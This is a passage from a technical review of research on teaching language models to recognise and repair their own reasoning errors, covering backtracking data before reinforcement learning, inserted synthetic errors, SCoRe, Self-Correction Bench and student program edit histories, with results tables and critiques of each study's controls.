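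The result partly reflects what the reward measures. Training rewarded each clean solution separately, which did not encourage the model to vary its attempts. A search record contains many attempts in a single answer, so the same reward also improves how those attempts work together. Rewarding the clean model for groups of attempts would have been a fairer test. Even so, when the clean model could sample repeatedly and a checker chose the answer, it was about as good before reinforcement learning as the search model was after it. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) is a theoretical study of SFT on shortest paths and of reinforcement learning that discovers how to backtrack. It reports agreement with the empirical finding that models able to backtrack benefit greatly from reinforcement learning.

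### Priming a model before reinforcement learning

Pretrained models differ widely in how much they gain from this kind of training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown problems with three or four numbers. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer as it began to check results and abandon failed attempts, both of which Llama rarely did.

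To find out whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers first primed the models with a small amount of SFT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote several sets of 1,000 training examples each. One set contained only backtracking, three combined it with one other habit (checking answers, setting intermediate goals or working backwards from the target), and one contained all four. After priming with any of these sets, Llama improved greatly under reinforcement learning, and with all four habits it matched or exceeded Qwen. When all four were present, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking and suppressed the other two.

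Two controls contained no reasoning. One left the space for the model's working empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to the same length as the real examples. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% with both, so extra length alone was not enough. Priming with examples that all had the right habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct solutions.

Every priming set that contained reasoning also contained backtracking, so the experiment can't compare corrections with error-free solutions. The results show that examples with backtracking are better than empty ones, but error-free examples might also have helped. The paper's continued pretraining experiment comes closer to a clean control, because both versions contained worked mathematics and only one was rich in habits such as backtracking.

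The result with wrong answers is less surprising because the examples still contained attempts, comparisons with the target and decisions to try something else, and a program can reward correct Countdown answers later. Wrong traces in ordinary mathematics may not work the same way.

### How many backtracks to include

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, added the missing error-free control. They used programs to write solutions with a fixed number of backtracks, from none to ten. They fine-tuned pretrained models on one such dataset at a time and then applied reinforcement learning.

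They did this for Countdown, Sudoku and a task called Arc-1D, where the solver sees examples of how a row of cells changes, infers the rule and applies it to a new row. The columns below give the number of backtracks in the training texts, and the entries are final accuracy in percent:

| Task and model | None | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
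| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc-1D, Llama3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

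All three models did best with no backtracks in Arc-1D, one in Countdown and five or ten in Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracks. The models' agreement is good evidence that the best number depends on the task, but three tasks are too few to show that difficulty is the reason. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 1.8% of the Arc-1D problems, 0.4% of the Countdown problems and none of the Sudoku problems, so the three tasks were almost equally hard by that measure. The tasks also differ in how many steps a solution takes and how soon an error becomes visible.

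The Sudoku results vary too much to establish exactly how many backtracks work best. Qwen2.5-3B scored zero with one backtrack and with ten, but 28.9% with five, which suggests that some training runs failed. For Llama, Cai and colleagues call ten backtracks markedly better than five, although the difference is only 1.7 points.

The Countdown differences are large, but the answers were not equally long. The paper's token counts for Qwen2.5-3B are about 109 with no backtracks and 796 with one. The printed example with one backtrack is much shorter than 796 tokens, so these counts probably describe what the trained models wrote. If so, training on single backtracks taught the model to search at much greater length, and the model trained without backtracks could have made about seven attempts with the same number of tokens. The study did not compare the models at equal token counts, so it does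 not overturn the earlier result on equal budgets.

However, length cannot explain the decline beyond one backtrack. Accuracy fell to 60.8% with two backtracks and 32.4% with three, although the token counts (883 and 745) were similar to the count with one. A possible reason is that every text has a fixed number of failures. If three wrong branches always come before the right one, the model can learn that its first three attempts are supposed to fail. Mixing texts with different numbers of backtracks would test this.

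Without any SFT, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-3B to 47.9% on Countdown, compared with 38.9% when it followed SFT on clean solutions. Training on clean solutions apparently made the model less likely to try alternatives, which it already did to some extent. On Arc-1D, reinforcement learning alone reached only 23.4%, against 90.1% after SFT on clean solutions. Here SFT seems to have taught the model the possible rules, after which practice in revising its guesses was of little use.

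Cai and colleagues also tried SFT on short solutions written by a previously trained model, comparing those that ended in right answers with those that ended in wrong ones. After reinforcement learning, both kinds changed accuracy in the same direction on every task tested but one. For Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, the two results were only 3 points apart. But when the researchers paired each problem in their best backtracking data with the solution to a different problem, reinforcement learning made almost no progress. This limits the claim that habits matter more than correctness, because priming can work with wrong answers only if the steps are about the given problem.

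### Results with newer models

In a 2026 revision, Cai and colleagues repeated the Countdown experiment with Qwen3.5-2B, a model released that February. It scored 35.2% with no backtracks, 47.6% with one, 32.1% with two and 29.3% with three. One backtrack was again best, but it beat clean solutions by 12 points, compared with 21 to 31 for the older models. The advantage may be smaller because the newer model had seen more self-correction before the experiment, but that model also differs from the older ones in size and other respects.

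In the revision, Cai and colleagues also report a small test on the MATH problems. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on either the original solutions or versions that a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had rewritten to include one error and its repair. After further training, accuracy was 20.8% with the original solutions and 25.7% with the rewritten ones. The gain suggests that a single backtrack may help outside puzzles too. But the researchers did not test error-free solutions rewritten by the same model, so some or all of the gain could come from the larger model's clearer or more detailed explanations.

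## Multiplication and Sudoku: when inserted errors fail to teach self-correction

In the puzzle experiments, a search program or a fixed procedure supplied the wrong steps, and researchers mostly compared final accuracy, which does not show whether a model trained on errors it did not make can correct its own. Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, measured this directly in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025).

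The Berkeley researchers took the idea from self-driving cars. A driving program trained only on correct driving drifted in a real car until it straddled the lane boundary, because it had seen few examples of how to get back. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera position during training and teaching the program to steer back into the lane. The researchers tried the equivalent for written reasoning, hoping to teach self-correction without the heavy computation of reinforcement learning.

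### How the errors got into the solutions

The experiment used three small pretrained models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, all in versions already tuned to follow instructions. For each model and task, the researchers trained two versions with the same settings. The clean version saw only error-free demonstrations. For the other version, 80% of the solutions were error-free and 20% contained one to four inserted errors at random steps. Their example multiplies 1234 by 5678. After four correct multiplications, it continues like this:

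| Training text | Part of the training target? |
|---|---|
| Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252. | No |
| Ah! I made a mistake. | Yes |
| Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252. | Yes |

The researchers masked only the wrong sum. Solutions contain only half an error on average, and this one has seven correct steps, so an error comes before about 7% of steps. In iGSM pretraining, inserted errors worked at rates of up to 50%.

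To make the errors realistic, the researchers read through mistakes made by models trained on clean data and chose six types for multiplication. Half of the errors inserted into additions are wrong carries, as in the example, and the others change one or two digits or add a small random number. The researchers tuned the frequencies of these types to get the best final accuracy from a separate Gemma model, so the design if anything favoured the method.

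The Sudoku puzzles were 4 × 4 grids that a solver can complete by filling, at each step, a cell that has only one possible number left. Half of the inserted errors were invalid moves, such as moves that break a rule of the puzzle. The other half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers. When the researchers inserted only invalid moves, the models did not learn to correct errors at all.

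### Accuracy against the clean twin

The researchers tested every model on 1,000 problems and graded only the final answer. In multiplication, training with errors raised accuracy by less than 5 points or not at all. In Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained roughly 10 points and Gemma gained nothing.

"Fails" in the title is too strong for those two Sudoku results. The clean Llama model solved 52.2% of the puzzles. At that level, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 10-point gain is too large to be due to chance in which puzzles were chosen.

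The multiplication results are harder to compare because the clean models differed so much in accuracy. Qwen already solved 92% of the problems, which left little to gain, while Llama solved 2.0%. For a seven-step solution, these scores correspond to error rates of about 1.2% and 43% per step. If Llama had learned to repair half of its errors, its accuracy would have risen to about 18%, so its small gain suggests that it repaired very few.

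### Recognising an error and repairing it

To measure repair separately, the researchers cut solutions off right after the first wrong step and had the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model immediately wrote that it had made a mistake, and as repaired if the next step was then correct. The errors came either from the program that had made the training data or from the clean-trained twin. The twin's errors stand in for the model's own, which may differ somewhat after training on corrections.

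The models recognised inserted errors much better than the twin's errors. On Sudoku, Qwen's recognition rate fell from 94% for inserted errors to 8% for the twin's. On multiplication, Gemma's fell from 83% to 20%. The best case was Qwen on multiplication, which recognised 100% of the inserted errors and 78% of the twin's, but its repair rate still dropped from 99% to 40%.

These rates help explain the accuracy results. By the formula for error and repair rates, repairing 40% of Qwen's multiplication errors would raise its accuracy from 92% to about 95%, which fits the small gain. A repair rate of 99% would have raised it to 99.9%.

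Most of Qwen's gain of roughly 10 points on Sudoku probably came from making fewer errors, not from correcting them. If it recognises only 8% of its errors, it can repair at most 8%, which by the same formula would add no more than about 3 points at any starting accuracy. Learning to write "I made a mistake" after bad moves may have taught the model which moves to avoid, even though it rarely recognised the bad moves it still made.

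The models also often recognised an error without repairing it. The paper prints two cases in which Qwen announces a mistake in a multiplication and then makes the same one again. Using the sum from the table as an illustration, the pattern is:

*Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252. Ah! I made a mistake. Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252.*

According to the researchers, a model that recognises an error but does not repair it almost always repeats it. They also report that Qwen repeats the original error in 25% of the multiplication cases it fails to repair. These claims are hard to reconcile. Qwen recognised 78% of the errors and repaired 40%, so it recognised about 38 of every 60 it failed to repair. If it nearly always repeated those, the figure would be above 60%.

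### Changes that did not help

More complicated ways of choosing where to place the errors did not improve correction, and neither did giving more weight in the loss to the tokens that recognise or correct an error. For Qwen on multiplication, the researchers tested all nine combinations of weights 1, 1.5 and 2 for the two kinds of token, and the recognition and repair rates stayed about the same.

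Greedy decoding might also have caused the repetition, but sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 made little difference to how often models repaired multiplication errors. Llama recognised more errors with sampling but still could not repair them.

In early experiments, the researchers also prompted language models to write more natural errors, but the models often stated in the text that they were making a mistake, or made errors that nobody would plausibly make. The share of solutions with errors stayed at 20%, so these experiments don't show whether more inserted errors would have helped.

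### The mismatch between inserted and own errors

Training with errors may have failed to teach self-correction in multiplication because checking a step is about as hard as doing it, so a model that gets a step wrong has no easy way to notice. The researchers added Sudoku to test this, since checking a move against the rules is much easier than finding one. Training with errors helped two of the models more in Sudoku than in multiplication. But Qwen recognised far fewer of its twin's errors in Sudoku, so the difficulty of checking cannot be the whole explanation.

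The researchers instead blame a mismatch between inserted errors and the errors that models make themselves. To test whether the program could produce the models' actual mistakes, they took 100 multiplication solutions with calculation errors from each clean model, cut them off just before the first wrong step, and had the program generate 10,000 candidate errors for that step. The model's exact error was among the candidates in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. It was often a common candidate, with a probability above 15% in 70% of Qwen's solutions and 30% of Gemma's.

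The program therefore inserts the right kinds of errors, but at random steps, most of which the model would have done correctly. To correct an inserted error, the model usually only has to write what it would have written anyway. Its own errors come at steps that are hard for it, and to correct one it has to get right a step that it has just got wrong.

Recognition may suffer for a related reason. A model could detect most inserted errors just because they differ from what it would have written. Under greedy decoding, its own errors are what it would have written, so it can't detect them this way. The paper does not test this explanation, but it would account for both the poor recognition and the repeated mistakes.

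Training on the clean twin's errors in the same format would test the mismatch most directly. The researchers did not do this, saying that it needs an accurate way to check steps and would come close to the reinforcement learning they wanted to avoid. But a program can check every step in both of their tasks, so the experiment would have been feasible. They also suggest that reinforcement learning succeeds because it trains on a model's own errors, but they report no reinforcement learning runs, so this suggestion depends on other work, in particular a 2024 method called SCoRe.

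### SCoRe and its supervised baselines

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model two attempts at each problem. After the first attempt, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. They used the same instruction whether the first attempt was right or wrong.

Before turning to reinforcement learning, they tried SFT on attempts by the model itself, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the version they call STaR, after an earlier method, they kept the cases in which the model had corrected a wrong first attempt, trained on them and repeated the process three times. In Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong solution with a separately generated right one. They also tried adding pairs in which both solutions were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The results for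 500 MATH problems, in percent, were:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

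The untrained model did much worse on its second attempt because it changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. Pair-SFT reduced that share to 7%, but the share of wrong answers that the model corrected rose only from about 10% to 11%. After Pair-SFT, the model scored 1.8 points higher on its second attempt than on its first. That is a net gain of 9 problems (27 wrong answers corrected and 18 right answers lost), which could easily be chance.

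Kumar and colleagues identify two ways in which SFT failed. One is distribution shift, where the errors the model makes in use differ from those in its training data. The training errors in Pair-SFT came from the original model, before this fine-tuning. During training, the model got better at repairing a fixed set of the original model's first attempts, and slightly better even on new problems. But it got worse at repairing its own current first attempts.

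The other failure is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to write the best first attempt it can and then copy it with few or no changes. Pair-SFT with right-right pairs is the extreme case, because the second attempt never corrected a wrong answer or made a correct one wrong. Repairing and copying can both fit the training data well, so training does not necessarily favour repair.

Programming tasks gave a result much like the one from Berkeley, which suggests that a model can become good at repairing errors it is given without being able to improve its own work. Pair-SFT raised a Gemini 1.0 Pro model's success at repairing given wrong programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. On another test, the model had to correct its own programs. Its corrections lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3% after training with Pair-SFT, but raised it from 52.4% to 64.6% after training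 with SCoRe.

### What reinforcement learning added

SCoRe addresses distribution shift by having the model write new first attempts throughout training, so it always trains on its current errors. This alone does not prevent behaviour collapse. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward correct second attempts, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

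They therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewards right second attempts but penalises the model for moving its first attempts away from those of the original model. This leaves it with errors to practise on. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is:

reward = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

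With α = 2, for example, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Copying the first attempt therefore always gives a lower reward than correcting a wrong one.

In the version published in 2025, Kumar and colleagues report that training without newly written first attempts cut the gain from the first to the second attempt from 4.4 points to 0.2. The gain was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. These figures come from 500 problems, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the first result suggests that practice on the model's current errors matters.

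The second attempt also roughly doubles how much the model writes. Reinforcement learning on single attempts alone reached 61.8% on MATH, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt. Still, corrections were a better use of the extra writing than more independent solutions. When Kumar and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose by 7.4 points if the model wrote all the solutions independently, and by 10.5 points if half of them were corrections.

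The benefit was smaller for Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters. Its accuracy after a second attempt rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but it already reached 23.0% on the first attempt. Almost all of this improvement came from a lower error rate. According to the 2025 version, interest moved to reinforcement learning on long single solutions after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. That setting differs considerably from two separate attempts.

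### Evidence in favour of invented errors

Some experiments had the opposite result. In LEMMA, adding invented errors helped much more than using only the student model's own. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Listening Thoughts*, report a similar advantage for invented errors when training a model to answer questions about sound recordings.

The model they trained was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For each training question, a larger model received the right answer and a detailed description of the recording, and wrote a plausible wrong solution based on mishearing some detail. Another large model then continued from a phrase such as "Let me listen again" to the right answer. For comparison, Kim and colleagues built the same kind of correction trace from wrong solutions that Qwen2.5-Omni wrote itself. They compared the two kinds of trace in SFT on about 50,000 questions. They also compared them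 in preference training, which started from a model that had already received SFT on a much larger set, 1.16 million solutions without correction traces. Accuracy on three benchmarks was:

| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without correction traces | 75.7 | 61.1 | 64.0 |
| SFT with the model's own errors | 72.9 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| SFT with invented errors | 74.6 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
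| Larger SFT, then preference training with own errors | 77.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| Larger SFT, then preference training with invented errors | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that invented errors are generally more effective than the model's own, but the evidence is mixed. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own errors gave better results on MMSU, and the two kinds of error were almost equally effective in preference training.

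Invented errors also yielded far more data than the model's own errors, with 31,400 correction traces against 4,100 from the same 50,000 questions. The model can supply a wrong solution only when it answers wrongly and writes out its reasoning. A second round of sampling added 4,300 traces, but 1,800 of them covered questions already in the set.

Quantity may explain part of the difference, but a simple version of this explanation does not fit the SFT results. Adding invented errors and their corrections lowered all three scores compared with using no correction traces. If such traces do harm in SFT, 4,100 of them should do less harm than 31,400, but the smaller set did more harm on MMAU and MMAR.

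A measurement by Kim and colleagues suggests why. Before training, the model already gave its own wrong solutions much higher probability than the invented ones. The average loss per token was 0.77 for its own and 2.51 for the invented ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 46% and 8%. The wrong solutions seem to have been part of the training target, so SFT on the model's own errors may have reinforced them, as Kim and colleagues suggest. The Berkeley experiment avoided this problem through masking. The measurement also supports the idea that a model could recognise errors from elsewhere simply because they look unfamiliar.

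Preference training on invented errors did teach the model to correct some of its own. Kim and colleagues examined 1,132 responses in which the model had settled on an answer and then reconsidered it with a phrase like "Wait". The model corrected 99 of the 408 answers that were initially wrong (24%) and changed 56 of the 724 that were initially right to wrong ones (8%). Training on errors the model didn't make can therefore help it correct its own under some conditions. In this case, the training taught the model to prefer corrected solutions to uncorrected ones, and a much larger model had written the corrections.

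### Separating mismatch from quantity

A first step would be to cut the number of invented errors in the sound experiment to 4,100, use the same questions as for the model's own errors, and mask the wrong solutions in both sets. If the invented errors still did better, the advantage could not be due to their number.

Multiplication would allow a more complete test, because a program can generate any number of errors and corrections. One model would train on errors inserted at random steps, a second on errors inserted at steps where an otherwise identical model trained on error-free solutions often fails, and a third on that model's actual errors. All three would get the same number of errors and the same form of correction. Comparing the first two would show whether an error's position matters, and comparing the last two would show whether its exact content does. Repeating the runs with different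 amounts of data would show whether more inserted errors can make up for their differences from actual errors.

It would be easy to collect enough of the clean Qwen model's own errors. The Berkeley researchers estimate that their models saw about 100,000 inserted errors in training. The clean model fails on 8% of multiplication problems, so it would make that many errors in about 1.25 million attempts, which is feasible for a model of this size. A further run would replace these errors during training with new ones from the current model, since SCoRe's results suggest that even a model's own errors become less useful as the model changes.

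## Recovery tests: whether models learn to repair errors already on the page

The Berkeley researchers used a recovery test, in which a model continues from a wrong step, because final accuracy does not show whether a model avoids errors or repairs them. The chance of a right answer has two parts:

P(right) = P(no error) × P(right | no error) + P(error) × P(right | error)

A recovery test supplies the error, so it measures only the last factor. It also lets researchers give every model the same errors, whereas in ordinary use each model makes its own. But a model that is better at mathematics will recover more often too, even if it has no habit of checking its work, so a good recovery test also needs to establish whether the model could have corrected the error at all.

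### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) shows a model the same error in two positions. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 is and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the model can continue a reply that already starts with the wrong answer. In the paper's example, the model corrects the user at some length but ends its own reply without adding anything.

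The benchmark, first released in July 2025, has three sets of problems:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions like this one, with wrong answers generated by a program.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school word problems. GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into each solution and carried it through to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 competition problems with wrong solutions that a language model really produced.

Even in the last set, the errors inserted into the tested model's reply come from a different model.

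Tsui defines the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 65.2% of the GSM8K-SC problems when the error was in the user's message, but only 1.9% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. A blind spot of zero means the error's position makes no difference. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering.

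Because the measure is a ratio, a model that corrects 2% of errors in both positions shows no blind spot, even though it can hardly repair errors at all. The two positions also give the model somewhat different tasks. When the wrong solution is in a user's message, the model is expected to respond, and it can solve the problem from scratch without finding the mistake. A wrong solution in the model's own reply looks nearly finished, and some models often added nothing to it.

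*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) supports the view that where an error appears affects whether a model corrects it. Agents rarely made explicit corrections when a wrong claim appeared in their own thoughts, but commonly did so when the identical claim appeared in a user message, a tool result or a stored memory.

### A skill the models already had

Much of the failure to repair errors seems to be a failure to start. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, average accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% for errors in the user's message. The Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, followed the same pattern. With the same weights, Qwen3-32B recovered in an average of 4.5% of cases across the three sets without reasoning, 79.3% with "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning switched on.

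In each of two models, Tsui also compared the activations when the error was in the user's message with those when it was in the model's reply, and found a direction that separates the two cases. Pushing Llama's activations along this direction raised its recovery rate on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while an equal push in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so there appear to be at least two ways to trigger a correction.

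A model may therefore need fine-tuning only to learn when to start a repair, which is much less to learn than how to make one.

### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

The early versions of *Self-Correction Bench* tested only existing models. A later version adds a training experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The data came from Mixture-of-Thoughts, a collection of long reasoning traces that Hugging Face released. Tsui took a 10% sample with a limit of 1,024 tokens per text, which left 5,306 traces, and trained for two passes with LoRA. These are the results in percent:

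| Test set | Error in user's message, before | Error in user's message, after | Error in model's reply, before | Error in model's reply, after | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 13.6 | 61.9 | 82.9 | 8.8 |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2 | 55.6 | 1.9 | 36.3 | 97.1 | 34.7 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1 | 29.5 | 2.0 | 23.2 | 88.9 | 21.2 |

The average blind spot fell by 76.0%, from about 90% to about 22%. Recovery from errors in the model's reply improved by 21 to 48 points, far more than sampling noise could explain.

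However, the fall in the blind spot overstates the improvement on two of the sets. Accuracy with errors in the user's message dropped by 12 points on SCLI5 and 10 points on GSM8K-SC, and because this accuracy is the denominator of the blind spot, the drop made the blind spot smaller. With the accuracies from before training as denominators, the blind spots after training would have been 22% instead of 9% on SCLI5 and 44% instead of 35% on GSM8K-SC. Accuracy may have dropped because the fine-tuned model wrote longer answers and ran into the 1,024-token output limit, or because training weakened some of its other abilities.

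Over 98% of the sampled traces were not mathematical, because the length limit removed most of the longer mathematical ones. Tsui concludes that training on them taught a general habit of correction rather than knowledge of mathematics. This is plausible, and it removes one of the main doubts about LEMA and LEMMA, where a teacher's corrections also contained worked mathematics on the same kinds of problems. It also fits the results on PRM800K-SC, where the Llama model recovered in 19.4% of cases before fine-tuning when "Wait" was added, compared with 23.2% after fine-tuning.

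LoRA was enough here, with at most 5.4 million tokens per pass. On iGSM, LoRA training on tens of billions of tokens brought little improvement to models previously trained only on error-free solutions. Although the two tasks are very different, these results are what one would expect if LoRA can make an existing ability easier to trigger but struggles to build a new one.

### Removing the corrections from the data

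Any training on long, careful answers might make a model less likely to stop after a wrong line, so comparing the model before and after training can't show that the corrections caused the change. Tsui therefore also fine-tuned a model on the same data without the error-correction content, and concludes from the result that this content accounts for a large share of the reduction in the blind spot.

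The control was imperfect because many of the remaining solutions answer multiple-choice questions by ruling out wrong options one at a time. A text that considers option B, rejects it for a stated reason and moves on to C resembles a correction trace, even though it never endorses B. If the stripped data still reduced the blind spot somewhat, the cause could be these eliminations or something unrelated to errors, such as the style of the answers. Stripping the corrections presumably also shortened the texts, so the two models may not have trained on the same number of tokens. A stricter control would use error-free solutions to open-ended questions, equal in length to the texts with corrections.

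DeepSeek used much more training, fine-tuning Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 600,000 reasoning traces that include corrections. These models' blind spots were 84.1% smaller on average than those of the Llama models Tsui used for comparison. The 8-billion-parameter model recovered from 59.9% of the errors in its reply on GSM8K-SC and 48.9% on PRM800K-SC, well above the LoRA model. Its accuracy when the errors were in the user's message also rose, to 69.2% and 49.1%, so it had probably become better at mathematics too. Oddly, it recovered in only 46.2% of cases on the trivial questions, compared with 61.9% for the LoRA model.

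### From inserted errors to ordinary problems

Tsui does not report testing the fine-tuned model on ordinary problems, which it would solve from scratch. The experiment therefore does not show whether overall accuracy rose.

Another of Tsui's measurements suggests that any gain would be modest. Tsui showed small models their own errors in a user's message, where models correct inserted errors well. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors. On ProcessBench, a set of model solutions to mathematics problems with marked errors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 9.9% of its own errors, and only 12.4% when the two hardest sources of problems were left out. The same model had corrected 65.2% of the inserted errors on GSM8K-SC.

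The problems differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But the Berkeley experiment found a similar gap within single tasks, where models often noticed an error and then repeated it. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to correct. Testing with longer reasoning might well reveal more of these errors.

Suppose a model makes an error on 20% of problems and solves the rest. If training raised its recovery rate from 1.9% to 36.3%, as on GSM8K-SC, its accuracy would increase by about 7 points. If it could repair only 10% of its own errors, it would gain at most 2 points over a model that repairs none. An increase in the share of problems with errors from 20% to just over 22% would cancel that gain.

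### Students' edit histories

Inserted errors are a poor guide to natural ones, so a large supply of real mistakes and their repairs would help. Programming students produce these whenever they run a program, see it fail and change it. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Alexis Ross et al., 2025) uses records of this process from Pencil Code, a free website where students write simple programs, for example to draw a snowman. The data cover more than a million students from 2015 to 2024. Each record contains the versions of a program that the student ran, in order, with the time of each run.

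The researchers continued pretraining GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on different versions of these data. One model trained on the real histories, a second on artificial histories that build the student's final program only by adding lines, and a third on the final programs alone. The artificial histories resemble error-free demonstrations in that they contain no abandoned attempts, but the final program may still be faulty because students do not always finish their work.

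For the recovery test, Ross and colleagues took programs that had failed to run, written by students whose work was not in the training data. They gave the model the history up to that point and had it write the rest. A recovery counted as successful if the last program ran without an error. They also varied the time stamp on the next version, as if the student had edited for a fraction of a second or for a minute. Later they added a model trained on more complex artificial histories, in which an edit could add or delete any number of lines anywhere in the program. The success rates, in percent, were:

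| Time until the next version | Real histories | Artificial, lines only added | Artificial, lines added and deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 64 | 39 | 41 |
| 1 second | 60 | 39 | 40 |
| 60 seconds | 64 | 45 | 40 |

The model trained on real histories was ahead by 19 to 25 points in every row, while each model's own rate varied by at most 6 points between rows. Its advantage over the model trained on the simpler artificial histories is partly built into the comparison, because a model that has only learned to add lines can't remove a faulty one, such as a line that uses the undefined colour "babyblue". It can succeed only where adding lines is enough, perhaps by defining the colour.

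The more complex histories are therefore the better comparison. They gave the model practice in deleting lines, yet it recovered no more often overall. Ross and colleagues suggest that this is because the program that generated the edits treated all lines alike, whereas students make mistakes much more often in some parts, such as function definitions. The program also chose which lines to delete at random, not in response to a failure, so the model could not learn which lines were likely to be wrong. Practice in deleting lines is apparently not enough if the training text gives no reason for the deletions.

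Several other differences could have contributed. Real histories contain changes of colour, comments and experiments as well as repairs, and they resemble the test material more closely. The researchers also trained models on equal numbers of unique tokens, but ran the recovery test on the full versions.

Running without an error is also a weak standard for a repair, since a model can meet it by deleting the faulty part of the drawing. Each student has a learned vector that identifies whose work the model is continuing. When the researchers replaced this vector with a strong student's in one experiment, more of the real-history model's programs ran, but the programs were less similar to what the original student eventually wrote.

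Unlike Tsui, Ross and colleagues tested ordinary generation, but they measured similarity to the student's final program, not correctness. Given only a student and a title, both of which had appeared in training, GPT-2 trained on real histories wrote final programs about as close to the students' as those from the model trained on final programs alone. When they used a larger, 1-billion-parameter model and equal numbers of unique tokens, the model trained on real histories scored slightly higher, 0.284 against 0.262 on a scale from 0 to 1. Imitating a student faithfully includes reproducing the student's mistakes, so these scores do not show whether the model makes fewer errors.

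The same models could provide that evidence. The real-history model writes sequences of programs, and running each program would show how often they fail and how often the model fixes its own mistakes.

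## Hidden graphs and planning: failed branches found by an exact checker

During training, an exact checker and a known solution can identify both that a branch has failed and which earlier step to return to, which the failure alone does not show. The model attempts a problem, the checker finds the branches that fail, and each failure becomes an example of where to resume. These errors are the model's own, unlike inserted errors or the dead ends of a search program.

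### Why copying solution paths can fail

*From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) works out conditions under which such training should succeed. One example is a proof that no coprime positive integers satisfy a² + b² = 6c². A solver might compare the sizes of the numbers, get stuck, and start again with remainders. Dividing by 2 gives no contradiction, because a and b could both be odd. Dividing by 3 gives one, because the left side leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 and the right side leaves none. The solver could hardly have ruled out the first two attempts without trying them.

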